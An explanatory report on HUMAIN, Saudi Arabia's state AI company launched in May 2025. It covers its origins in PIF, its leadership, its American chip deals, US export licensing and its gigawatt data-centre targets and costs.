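# HUMAIN: the launch of Saudi Arabia's state AI company in May 2025 and what followed

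## Saudi AI before May 2025 and the announcement of HUMAIN

On 12 May 2025, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced HUMAIN, a Saudi state AI company, with himself as chairman. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, founded and owned it. President Donald Trump arrived in Riyadh the next day for the Saudi-US Investment Forum, where HUMAIN announced its first deals for American chips.

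### The fund, the oil plan and the megawatt

PIF, founded in 1971, invests the Saudi state's money, much of which comes from oil. By May 2025 it held about $925 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Launches New AI Firm Ahead of Trump’s Visit* (2025). It operates mostly inside Saudi Arabia, where it buys shares in existing companies and founds new ones. By its own count, it had created 103 companies since 2017. The Crown Prince, who is also prime minister and in practice the country's ruler, chairs PIF's board, and a governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, manages the fund.

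Much of PIF's domestic spending serves Vision 2030, the government's 2016 plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. Soliman (2025), in *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambition, and what it means for the United States*, puts oil's historical share at more than 40% of GDP and 80% of export revenue. AI suits the plan because data centres use a lot of electricity and Saudi Arabia has energy to spare. Soliman writes that the kingdom wants to sell computing across Africa and Asia, much as it now sells fuel. It is uncertain whether this will be profitable. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told Goldman (2025), in *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future*, that the Saudis "really believe the promises of Silicon Valley executives" that investing early will bring a sizable income from outside oil.

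The industry measures a data centre's capacity by the electrical power it can supply to its equipment, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts), because power limits how many chips the building can run and cool. Floor area is a poor guide to that number, and a count of chips goes out of date with each new generation. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Humain, Tareq Amin, US chip vendors, Deutsche Telekom* (2025) cites IBM's rule of thumb that an average data centre draws up to 100 megawatts and a "hyperscale" one, with more than 5,000 servers, draws more. According to official figures in Fortune (2026), all the data centres in Saudi Arabia together had 68 megawatts of capacity in 2021, less than a single hyperscale site by IBM's measure.

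### Separate state efforts

Several Saudi state bodies were already working on AI before HUMAIN, each with its own staff and suppliers. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, was strongest in research. According to Constellation Research's profile *Yaser Al-Onalzan*, the man who ran the agency's National Center for AI led a team of over 600 scientists and engineers. The team produced ALLaM, a language model for Arabic and English, which IBM began offering to its business customers in May 2024 (IBM, 2024).

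PIF had its own AI company, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI). It was founded in 2021 and sold systems for smart cities, energy, healthcare and finance, according to Arab News' *Saudi crown prince launches HUMAIN to position Kingdom as global AI hub* (2025).

The state oil company, Saudi Aramco, had set up a subsidiary, Aramco Digital, in 2023. Unlike most of the others, Aramco already had a sizeable working AI data centre. It held 19,000 processors from the American chipmaker Groq, which specialises in inference, the running of trained models to answer requests. According to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*, Aramco announced another $1.5 billion in February 2025 to expand the centre.

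NEOM, the futuristic city project in north-west Saudi Arabia, has a technology company that took the name Tonomus in 2022. CIO World Asia (2022) listed among its plans 300 kilometres of fibre, 200 mobile-phone sites, a half-billion-dollar data centre called ZeroPoint and a mixed-reality "metaverse" copy of NEOM. Asharq Al-Awsat's *NEOM Tech and Digital Company Steps into the Future as ‘Tonomus’* also mentions a partnership with Oracle.

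SDAIA had a model and researchers, Aramco had inference hardware, and SCAI sold applications. Aramco Digital, Tonomus and SDAIA had overlapping plans for data centres, and PIF was also developing an AI hub with Google. These separate efforts were awkward for a country trying to buy scarce chips from a handful of American firms.

Talk of a single large company began in the autumn of 2024. At the Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh's yearly investment conference, people expected PIF to unveil an AI group on the scale of Alat, its new electronics manufacturer, with a role like that of G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Middle East AI News' *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group* reported the rumours and noted that no announcement came. A week later, Bloomberg's reporters Nair, Martin and Ludlow described the plan, citing unnamed people familiar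 with it. "Project Transcendence" would be a state-backed entity with as much as $100 billion, intended to rival the Emirates. It would invest in data centres and start-ups, recruit talent and press technology companies to place resources in the kingdom, and it might use the Google hub as its starting point.

HUMAIN closely resembles Project Transcendence, and Shapiro (2025) writes in *Saudi Arabia Launches Humain, New State AI Company Ahead of Trump Visit* that it "appears to have evolved" from that project. But PIF did not use the name Transcendence when it launched HUMAIN, and it attached no sum to the new company. The $100 billion figure came from anonymous sources describing a plan, so it can't be taken as HUMAIN's budget.

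### The press release of 12 May

The most useful copy of PIF's short announcement is in OMalia's email *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), which contains the full text. FTI Consulting, a public relations firm working for PIF, filed the email with the US Justice Department on 15 May, as US law requires of firms that do publicity for foreign governments.

In the announcement, PIF described HUMAIN as a "unified operating company" that would "operate and invest" across the whole business of AI. An operating company hires engineers, runs machines and sells a service, whereas an investment fund buys stakes in other companies. PIF promised data centres, AI infrastructure and cloud computing (computing power that customers rent over a network), along with models and finished "solutions". It also promised one of the world's most powerful multimodal Arabic language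 models, able to handle images or sound as well as text, but gave no test result to support that ranking.

PIF's most concrete statement was that HUMAIN would "streamline various data center initiatives, procure hardware" and speed up the adoption of AI. This came close to admitting that the kingdom's earlier efforts had been disorganized. HUMAIN was to buy the kingdom's chips and bring its scattered data center plans together. PIF named energy, healthcare, manufacturing and financial services as the sectors it would serve.

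The rest is salesmanship about Saudi Arabia's location "at the nexus of three continents", its young population, and its first place in the 2024 Global AI Index for government AI strategy. That ranking grades official plans and commitment, so an investor could learn little from it about what Saudi engineers had built.

PIF announced HUMAIN without giving a budget or a capacity in megawatts. It named the chairman but no chief executive, and it advertised an Arabic model without using the name ALLaM, although SDAIA had released a model under that name a year earlier. Within a day or so, the chief executive appeared in public and gave a capacity target. PIF also wrote nothing on AI safety, including how HUMAIN would test its models, limit their misuse or guard the hardware it was about to buy. Launch announcements often lack such detail.

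HUMAIN's own material divided its mandate into four layers, which Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain* listed on launch day: infrastructure, cloud, data and models, and applications. The industry calls a company that covers all four "full-stack". Each layer can be a customer of the one beneath it. For example, a hospital application uses a language model, the model runs on rented cloud capacity, and the cloud needs chips in a powered building. A company that owns all four layers can fill its own data centres and keep the margin at every step, but it also has to be good at four rather different trades. HUMAIN's website, quoted by Shapiro, promised "No patchwork, no vendors to juggle", though by the end of launch week the company itself was working with Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco and Amazon.

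### The date

HUMAIN was launched on Monday 12 May 2025, the day before the forum. AFP's *Saudis launch new AI firm ahead of Trump trip* (2025) reported the launch from Riyadh that day, on the eve of the president's arrival, and Bloomberg published its story at 2:57 PM UTC. OMalia's covering email is marked 8:32 AM the same day without a time zone, but in any zone it would still have been Monday in Riyadh. Some later accounts are a day late, placing the founding at the forum or, as Jordan Daily did, during Trump's visit.

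The mistake is easy to make because PIF's publicists plainly promoted the launch as part of the story of Trump's visit. In the email, OMalia introduced the release with the words "As you prepare for President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia this week". Soliman goes further, calling the launch "explicitly timed" to coincide with the visit. The email supports him on how PIF's agents promoted the news, but it doesn't establish why the Crown Prince chose that Monday. The release itself doesn't mention Trump or the forum.

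### What HUMAIN took over

Staff moved to HUMAIN before assets did. According to Shapiro, HUMAIN already had staff from Aramco Digital, SDAIA and Tonomus at its launch, and some had updated their LinkedIn pages to show the move. The same day, Middle East AI News published a management list that came from HUMAIN's own chatbot. It named Yaser Al-Onaizan of SDAIA's research centre as deputy chief executive and George Nazi of SCAI as head of applications.

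In August 2025, Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* described HUMAIN as a merger of SCAI and SDAIA's model-building team, with experts from Aramco Digital and Tonomus. HUMAIN had also taken over the development and sale of ALLaM.

The legal transfer of SCAI is harder to date. On 12 May, Arab News still described SCAI as PIF's arm for AI. In October, PIF and Aramco said PIF had "recently" transferred it to HUMAIN, and Varghese dated the transfer to "recent months" in *Aramco to acquire minority stake in PIF’s AI company HUMAIN*. The transfer therefore took place between May and October 2025.

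Aramco's assets took much longer to move into HUMAIN. By August 2025, HUMAIN's chief executive was telling Semafor that HUMAIN and Groq hosted the inference hub. Yet in October Aramco had signed only a non-binding outline agreement to put its AI business into HUMAIN, with no list of what would move. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reported that the deal closed in November 2026, with Aramco taking 49% of the company and PIF keeping 51%.

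SDAIA remained a government agency. In the week of the launch, Nvidia promised it its own supply of up to 5,000 chips, and Aramco Digital reached separate agreements with Nvidia and Qualcomm. Three Saudi state bodies were therefore still dealing with Nvidia the day after PIF announced a unified company.

### Tareq Amin

Tareq Amin, the Jordanian-American engineer and manager in charge of bringing this together, came from telecoms. According to the Milken Institute, he worked in network planning at T-Mobile, as a vice-president at the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and in a senior technology post at the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio. He then moved to the Japanese group Rakuten, where in 2021 he launched Rakuten Symphony, which sells automated network software to other operators, and in 2022 became chief executive of Rakuten Mobile.

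Tareq Amin abruptly quit Rakuten in August 2023 and wrote that his "next mission" would be Saudi Arabia's digital revolution, according to siliconindia's *Aramco Digital appoints Ex-Rakuten chief Tareq Amin as CEO*. By the end of that year he was running Aramco Digital. He resigned in December 2024 and, according to TelecomTV, promised to reveal a major new role in 2025. Shapiro quotes a later post in which Amin said he would have the honour of leading a "groundbreaking national AI strategy". HUMAIN, or something like it, was evidently in preparation for months before the announcement.

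On 12 May, HUMAIN's chatbot named Tareq Amin as chief executive when asked. Bridgemena's *Tareq Amin Appointed CEO of “Humain” to Boost Saudi Arabia’s AI Leadership* (2025), a notice from Riyadh, announced his appointment the next day. NVIDIA also quoted him as chief executive in its statement on the forum deal. His record is in building large networks quickly and automating them, which is decent preparation for data centres and cloud services. For language models, HUMAIN had Al-Onaizan, who had worked on speech and language at Amazon for five years before he ran SDAIA's centre.

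### A head of government in the chair

Amin answers to a board under the Crown Prince. Its other members include government ministers, PIF executives and the chief executives of Aramco and Sanabil, a PIF-owned investment company, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN launches most advanced Arabic AI* (2025).

Goldman interviewed several analysts in launch week. Leber said PIF's founding of HUMAIN was a sign that AI was a strategic priority for the government, with "enormous capital" available. Martin Makaryan, a policy analyst at Johns Hopkins, also saw a geopolitical motive, since leadership in AI, at least within the Middle East, would serve several of the Crown Prince's long-term aims. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more worried. She said Gulf states have energy, money and "regulatory cut-through because of authoritarian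 regimes", and she feared what would happen once they no longer needed the United States.

None of the three discussed the chairmanship itself, but its consequences follow from the Crown Prince's other posts. As prime minister, he heads the government that makes the rules on data and AI. He also chairs both PIF, which owns HUMAIN, and HUMAIN itself, where he oversees management. If the company needs land, a grid connection or a contract with a ministry, he can decide for both the company and the government, which probably speeds things up. But a Saudi regulator who criticised HUMAIN would be criticising the prime minister's own company, and HUMAIN had no shareholder independent of him who could object to a bad investment. For most purposes, an American official who licenses chips for HUMAIN is licensing them to the Saudi state.

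His chairmanship of HUMAIN is weaker evidence of how closely he attends to the business. He also chairs Alat and PIF itself, and nobody running a government can supervise them all in detail. HUMAIN's spending shows the state's purpose more clearly. One analyst told Fortune in September 2026 that its venture fund was "industrial policy in a venture wrapper", because it offered companies money in return for placing computing or talent in the kingdom.

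Aramco's arrival as a shareholder changed little here. Aramco's *Board of directors* lists as its chairman Yasir Al-Rumayyan, the governor of PIF.

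## The Riyadh investment forum, the first chip deals and US export permission

President Trump began a tour of the Gulf at the forum in Riyadh on 13 May 2025. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AMD's Lisa Su, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined him there, according to Goldman. Trump had come for Saudi investment, while HUMAIN wanted American chips. The Crown Prince had promised in January to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Trump now wanted $400 billion more.

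### HUMAIN at the forum

Nvidia (2025) reported that Huang spoke about the Saudi projects during Trump's state visit with the Crown Prince. "AI, like electricity and internet, is essential infrastructure for every nation," Huang said, adding that Nvidia was building it in Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN. This was Nvidia's pitch for "sovereign AI", the idea that a country needs its own computing infrastructure. Huang used almost the same words about HUMAIN at a second forum that November.

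Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi minister of communications and information technology, thanked Nvidia, Amazon and Qualcomm on the kingdom's behalf in the announcements of their deals. He called the Nvidia deal a "turning point" that would prepare "a new industrial revolution". Amin called it a bold step towards "the Kingdom's ambitions". Both men presented HUMAIN as a national project without naming a customer for the computing power it planned to sell.

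The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the day's deals mentions neither HUMAIN nor Nvidia. The Saudi AI company it names is DataVolt, a data centre developer that planned to invest $20 billion in the United States. The fact sheet lists AMD among six companies committing $80 billion "in both countries" but gives no breakdown, so the sum may or may not include AMD's deal with HUMAIN. The White House was mainly advertising Saudi money coming to America, which may explain why it left out HUMAIN. But it also listed exports of aircraft and gas turbines, and chips for HUMAIN would have been an export too.

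### The terms of the deals

Nvidia (2025), AMD (2025) and Qualcomm (2025) published terms that week, as did Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption*. None of the four American companies described a binding order for chips.

| Partner | Size | Period | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 500 megawatts and several hundred thousand GPUs, no price | Five years | Partnership, with HUMAIN investing |
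| AMD | Up to $10 billion for 500 megawatts | Five years | Agreement to invest jointly |
| AWS | More than $5 billion | Not given | Plan to invest jointly |
| Qualcomm | No amount | Not given | Memorandum of understanding |

Under its deal with Nvidia, HUMAIN was to build data centres over five years with a projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts, holding several hundred thousand GPUs. The first phase was a single supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips, Nvidia's newest product at the time. Many later reports wrongly give 18,000 as the number of chips for the full 500 megawatts.

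The first 18,000 chips can't account for 500 megawatts. Two weeks later, Amin told the Financial Times, in *Saudi Arabia seeks to use financial might* (2025), that the first plant would draw 50 megawatts for 18,000 chips and that 500 megawatts would support about 180,000. That is roughly 2.8 kilowatts of capacity per chip, a tenth of what each would need if 18,000 chips filled 500 megawatts. Even 180,000 is rather low for "several hundred thousand", and neither company has explained the difference.

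AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, divided the work more clearly. HUMAIN would provide the buildings, power and fibre links, while AMD would supply processors and software. The sites would stretch from Saudi Arabia to the United States. But AMD wrote that "the parties" would invest up to $10 billion, without giving either side's share. One day after HUMAIN's launch, AMD also wrote that first deployments were "already underway". This is hard to reconcile with Amin's statement on 28 May that HUMAIN would begin buying chips from the American companies within 30 days.

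Middle East AI News' *Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD* described the May deal as a joint venture that also included the network equipment maker Cisco, with 50 megawatts due by the end of 2025. AMD's own May announcement did not call it a joint venture, but in November AMD (2025) said that it, Cisco and HUMAIN would invest in one. Operations were now to begin in 2026 with 100 megawatts, which was twice the capacity reported in May and at least a few months later. The target for 2030 was up to 1 gigawatt.

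AWS and HUMAIN planned to invest more than $5 billion in a partnership that included an "AI Zone", a group of data centres with AWS's own servers and software. Amazon was already spending a separate $5.3 billion on a Saudi cloud region due in 2026. HUMAIN would sell applications built on AWS technology and help develop a marketplace where Saudi government bodies could obtain AI software. Six months later, Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) still called the investment a "joint plan" and said the money would cover training and AWS services as well as hardware.

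Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, made the weakest commitment. Its memorandum of understanding recorded an "intent to enter a strategic collaboration" on data centres using Qualcomm processors. The idea was to split inference between HUMAIN's data centres and phones or other devices with Qualcomm chips. Qualcomm also agreed with Alswaha's ministry to set up a chip design centre in the kingdom, which Amin later said would employ 500 engineers. Qualcomm followed up in October 2025 with a programme to deploy inference hardware in Saudi Arabia.

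### The $23 billion total

The most quoted figure for these deals, $23 billion, comes from Amin, who told the Financial Times that HUMAIN had signed deals worth that much with American technology groups, including the four above. A day later, *Humain to bankroll AI startups with $10bn fund* (Kumar, 2025) credited the number to the newspaper without saying it came from Amin, which made it look like an independent count.

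The published figures account for $17 billion of the $23 billion. The newspaper put the AMD deal at $10 billion and the Qualcomm deal at $2 billion, though Qualcomm's announcement did not include that figure, and AWS's $5 billion makes up the rest. Nvidia's chips are the most likely explanation for the remaining $6 billion or so, but Nvidia gave no price, and Amin may have been counting other deals too.

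Even if the $23 billion total is right, it combines different kinds of figures. AMD's is a maximum that two companies would share, AWS's is for a joint plan with no end date, and Qualcomm's comes from a memorandum. The total therefore reflects what HUMAIN and its partners hoped to do together, not HUMAIN's budget or the value of American chip sales.

### What Washington changed in May 2025

HUMAIN couldn't import the chips without permission from the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sorts countries into groups and requires an export licence for advanced AI chips going to some of them. Saudi Arabia is in group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and chips going there already needed a licence before 2025.

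In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). On 13 May, the day of the forum, the Commerce Department announced it was dropping the rule. Goldman wrote that day that Trump had "granted" HUMAIN increased access to chips.

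That was legally premature. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a later BIS rule, the May decision left the worldwide requirement in the regulations, but BIS stopped enforcing it for most countries. BIS kept enforcing the requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners, and for companies headquartered in D:5 countries, which include China. Exports to Saudi Arabia therefore still needed licences. The forum showed that the new administration was inclined to grant them, and Amin told the Financial Times he was optimistic, but HUMAIN waited six months for its approval.

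### The larger plan and the smaller approval

The approval came on 19 November 2025, while the Crown Prince was in Washington for another US-Saudi investment forum. Earlier that day, HUMAIN (2025) had announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years. AWS would install and run up to 150,000 GPUs in the AI Zone in Riyadh. Musk's AI company, xAI, would develop data centres with HUMAIN, starting with a site of at least 500 megawatts. The 18,000 GB300 chips from the May deal would go into their first shared cluster. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang told investors Nvidia's "deep partnership with Elon and xAI" had brought the opportunity to Saudi Arabia.

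HUMAIN's new plan for 600,000 chips over three years covered both Saudi Arabia and the United States, where it would build with an American company called Global AI. The May plan, for "several hundred thousand" chips over five years, covered only Saudi Arabia. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* identified the addition of the United States as the key difference. HUMAIN did not publish how many chips were for each country, so the Saudi part of the plan may have grown a lot or hardly at all.

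Hours later, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42 to buy only "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300 chips. This could mean 35,000 between them, but *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) gives the number as 35,000 each. The word "equivalent" suggests that HUMAIN could buy other chips with the same total performance. By Amin's ratio, 35,000 chips would need a little under 100 megawatts. That allowance was nearly twice the size of the first Nvidia cluster but under 6% of the 600,000, though chips for the American sites needed no export licence.

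The department made its approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuous monitoring. It did not publish the requirements, and its statement that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them suggests that some details were still open when it announced the approval. The first Nvidia shipment reached HUMAIN in December, according to Arabian Business.

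### The UAE moves ahead

In July 2026 the United Arab Emirates obtained much easier terms. BIS moved it from country group D:4 to A:5, which is eligible for more licence exceptions. UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American ones operating there could now import advanced AI chips without a licence. Everyone else in the country still needed one. The two Emirati companies had until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies", or they would have to apply to keep their status.

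The official reasons in the Federal Register are the UAE's military cooperation with the United States, its investments there, and its controls on trade in sensitive goods. BIS also had an export control officer in the UAE who worked with the authorities against smuggling.

Saudi Arabia had no such status by September 2026, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Mohammed Soliman, who advises on AI at the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that HUMAIN was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". If so, Aramco's purchase of 49% of HUMAIN that November did little to help, because the money came from another Saudi state company.

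HUMAIN meanwhile kept planning for more chips to come. In October 2026 it announced a programme with Nvidia for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the last quarter of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027 (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) added that 50 megawatts were for an unnamed American customer. If these GPUs come on top of the first 18,000, the total is about 45,000, more than the November 2025 approval covers.

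### China, leverage and American technology

American critics of the sales worry most about China, the Gulf's biggest trading partner. Smugglers could resell chips from a Saudi warehouse, or a Chinese company could use them inside the kingdom. BIS guidance from 2026 addresses the second risk on paper. Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* explains that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for such chips wherever it operates, including Riyadh. The guidance doesn't address smugglers, who don't apply for licences. Huang acknowledged chip smuggling to China in testimony to Congress, according to Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026). His testimony is evidence of a general problem and does not implicate HUMAIN.

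Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security had a different objection, which would hold even if no chip ever left Saudi Arabia. She told Goldman that she feared "short-term trade deals for short-term benefit" that would weaken America's long-term advantage. Computing power is scarce, and what American companies install in the Gulf is subject to Gulf governments. That would include the xAI project's first cluster, which HUMAIN said would support the training of future Grok models, xAI's main product. Data centres in the Gulf are also at risk of attack, and in March 2026 drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE.

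Egan thought some partnerships with the Gulf made sense for security reasons, and that the United States had "a lot of leverage" and should use it.

Supporters of the sales respond that the Gulf will build AI with or without American technology, and that it would be better for the United States to supply it. The Commerce Department justified the November approval as a way to promote "continued American AI dominance". In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Middle East Institute, 2026), Soliman calls the policy "Compute Diplomacy" and values the approval as a precedent for later deals. OpenAI argued similarly in January 2025 that Gulf capital would flow to China if the United States didn't welcome it. Some of those making this argument stood to gain from it. Nvidia had lobbied for looser controls, and OpenAI was in investment talks with HUMAIN by late May.

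Egan and Soliman both want the Gulf states closer to the United States, but they differ on how much control Washington should keep after the sale. A company that depends on Nvidia chips and software will find it hard to switch, which supports Soliman's argument. But that dependence gives Washington influence only while it can still refuse the next shipment. The November approval kept that power by setting a ceiling and conditions. Washington gives up some of it by granting licence-free status, and the UAE's deadline for its two companies looks like an attempt to replace it with American ownership.

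HUMAIN's assurances fit the supporters' case well. Amin told the Financial Times that the company had been "deliberate" in choosing American suppliers and wanted an American technology group as a shareholder in its data centre business. He offered customers a "real-time inventory" that would let them check immediately how a data centre was using their information. He also expected a Saudi law that would place each data centre under the laws of its tenant's home country. These promises would mostly protect a company like xAI from Saudi interference. They do much less to prove to an American inspector that every chip is still in its rack. Washington relies on the unpublished conditions of the licence for that.

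Congress was considering tighter rules by the end of 2026. After Huang left Nvidia that November, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, including the Chip Security Act. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted export controls in the annual defence bill. Soliman told Hancock that HUMAIN's deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive the change at Nvidia. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, but he predicted fewer "splashy announcements" and more checks on where its chips end up.

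## The gigawatt targets, the data centres built so far and who pays

Amin gave the fullest early account of HUMAIN's capacity targets in an interview with the Financial Times in late May 2025. Kumar reported that the company planned to build 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, at a cost of $77 billion at current prices. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia together had 467 megawatts of capacity in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures cited by Hancock.

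### How the targets changed

| Date | Who gave the figure | By 2030 | By 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amin, Financial Times | 1.9 GW | 6.6 GW |
| June 2025 | Amin, AMD event | 1.9 GW | 6 GW |
| August 2025 | Semafor | 1.9 GW | 6 GW |
| 7 September 2026 | Amin, Semafor | "towards 3 gigawatts", no year | None |
| 9 September 2026 | Fortune | 1.9 GW | Over 6 GW |
| November 2026 | PIF and Aramco | 3 GW | None |

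The 2034 target fell by 600 megawatts within weeks. That is more than the combined capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026, and Amin did not explain whether he had cut the target or rounded it down. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* (2025) attributed the June figures to the joint venture with AMD, which had been a 500-megawatt project a month earlier. Amin was more likely giving totals for HUMAIN, because Semafor reported the same two figures for the whole company in August.

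The 2030 target rose from 1.9 to 3 gigawatts. "What we've declared is a build towards 3 gigawatts," Amin told Martin (2026) in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*. When Martin asked whether he was raising the target, Amin said only that he was preparing contingencies, as if 3 gigawatts were already the plan. Two days later, Fortune still gave the target as 1.9 gigawatts. PIF and Aramco then stated a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 in the November press release that Abdel Azim reproduced. Neither they nor Amin explained the increase. The new figure could include capacity that partners own or the computing assets Aramco was bringing in, but this is a guess.

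In June 2025 Amin promised that HUMAIN would have 50 megawatts by the end of that year and add another 50 every quarter after it. That comes to 1,050 megawatts over the 21 quarters to the end of 2030, a little over half of the 1.9-gigawatt target and about a third of 3 gigawatts. The quarterly figure may have covered only the AMD venture. Amin also mentioned two campuses under construction in Riyadh with eleven data centres of 200 megawatts each, or 2.2 gigawatts, so he must have expected much larger steps later.

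To reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2030, HUMAIN would have to add about 750 megawatts a year from the start of 2027, or less, depending on how much is already running by then. The entire Saudi data centre industry added about 400 megawatts between 2021 and early 2026, which is less than 100 a year.

The targets also imply far more chips than the 35,000 that Washington approved in November 2025. At Amin's ratio of about 2.8 kilowatts a chip, 1.9 gigawatts would power about 680,000 chips and 3 gigawatts nearly 1.1 million. Newer chips need more power each, so the count would be lower, perhaps 900,000 for 3 gigawatts at the ratio in HUMAIN's latest Nvidia plan.

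### What $77 billion would buy

Dividing $77 billion by 6.6 gigawatts gives about $11.7 million a megawatt. In September 2026 Amin told Martin that the industry builds data centres for $11 million to $12 million a megawatt, so his two statements are consistent. But it matters a great deal whether that price includes the chips.

Amin's price probably doesn't include the GPUs. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the construction contract for one HUMAIN site at about $1 billion, or $10 million a megawatt. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes a contract with the Saudi firm Al Moammar Information Systems for 250 megawatts at more than 8.77 billion riyals, or about $9.4 million a megawatt. Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment therefore account for most of Amin's price. A loan HUMAIN signed in November 2026 provides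 up to $293 million for GPUs and their deployment in about 25 megawatts, or up to another $11.7 million a megawatt.

AMD's May 2025 deal is a useful check because it covered both the chips and the data centres. It was worth up to $10 billion for 500 megawatts, or $20 million a megawatt. With chips, then, 6.6 gigawatts would cost roughly $130 billion to $155 billion, and 3 gigawatts $60 billion to $70 billion. Without chips, 3 gigawatts would cost $33 billion to $36 billion at Amin's own rate.

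HUMAIN does not intend to pay for all the chips. Amin described two businesses to Martin. In one, HUMAIN builds data centres to order for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), which buy the GPUs themselves, so HUMAIN mostly provides the buildings and a good electricity supply. In the other, it runs models on its own hardware and sells access to them. That could earn more per megawatt, but HUMAIN has to buy the chips and bears the loss if they sit idle or go out of date. It has not published how it would divide the 3 gigawatts between the two, and its capital needs could vary by more than $30 billion depending on the split.

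### What is running and what is planned

| Project | Capacity | Latest reported stage | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Cisco system | Not published | Running | Live since August 2026 |
| Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 MW | Under construction | 2028 |
| Al-Saad data centre | 100 MW, optional expansion to 200 MW | Out to tender | Not given |
| Al-Saad campus | 6 GW | Contractor chosen for infrastructure | See below |
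| Nvidia expansion | Up to 84 MW | Announced | Late 2026 to August 2027 |
| AMD and Cisco, next phase | Up to 250 MW | Announced | From second half of 2027 |
| Together AI data centre | 250 MW | Announced | Not given |

The AMD system is the clearest case of working capacity. Cisco (2026) announced on 31 August that AMD's MI355X chips, linked by Cisco's networking equipment, were serving HUMAIN's customers in Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN rents them out for both training and inference. Amin had promised 50 megawatts for the end of 2025, so the system was eight months late. Outsiders can't tell whether it reaches 50 megawatts, because the announcement gives neither its location nor its capacity.

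HUMAIN also has the Groq inference hub that began under Aramco. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reported in September 2026 that the company had deployed several facilities using technology from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. But without a megawatt figure for each site, nobody can calculate HUMAIN's share of the kingdom's capacity.

Two larger sites were due to open by then. In August 2025 Amin said HUMAIN had broken ground in Riyadh and Dammam, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). He expected both sites to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each. But Semafor reported in August 2025 that HUMAIN had secured electricity for only one 100-megawatt data centre and was still discussing the rest with the energy minister and power companies. The AMD system may be in one of these buildings.

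HUMAIN and DataVolt have started construction at Oxagon, NEOM's industrial city on the Red Sea. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected date for the first 100 megawatts, part of a 360-megawatt phase on a campus that could reach 1.5 gigawatts. Nexithon Technologies expects capacity to arrive in stages from the last quarter of 2027. Both schedules are well behind the original agreement, which NEOM and DataVolt signed in February 2025, before HUMAIN existed, and which aimed to have the full 1.5 gigawatts running by 2028.

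Al-Saad, about 130 kilometres east of Riyadh, is the most important site for the 2030 target. MEED Projects' *Humain* describes a 24-square-kilometre campus there with six plots of 1 gigawatt each, two of them in the first phase. Its database entry from May 2026 values the project at $47.9 billion and records progress as zero. It also lists completion in November 2029, but that date is very unlikely to apply to all six plots because HUMAIN didn't expect 6 gigawatts before 2034.

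In September 2026 MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported an "early contractor involvement" award for the campus, in which a builder joins while the client is still designing the project and helps to plan and price it. The award is progress, but this stage usually comes well before most of the construction. The 100-megawatt data centre that HUMAIN put out to tender in October is also at Al-Saad.

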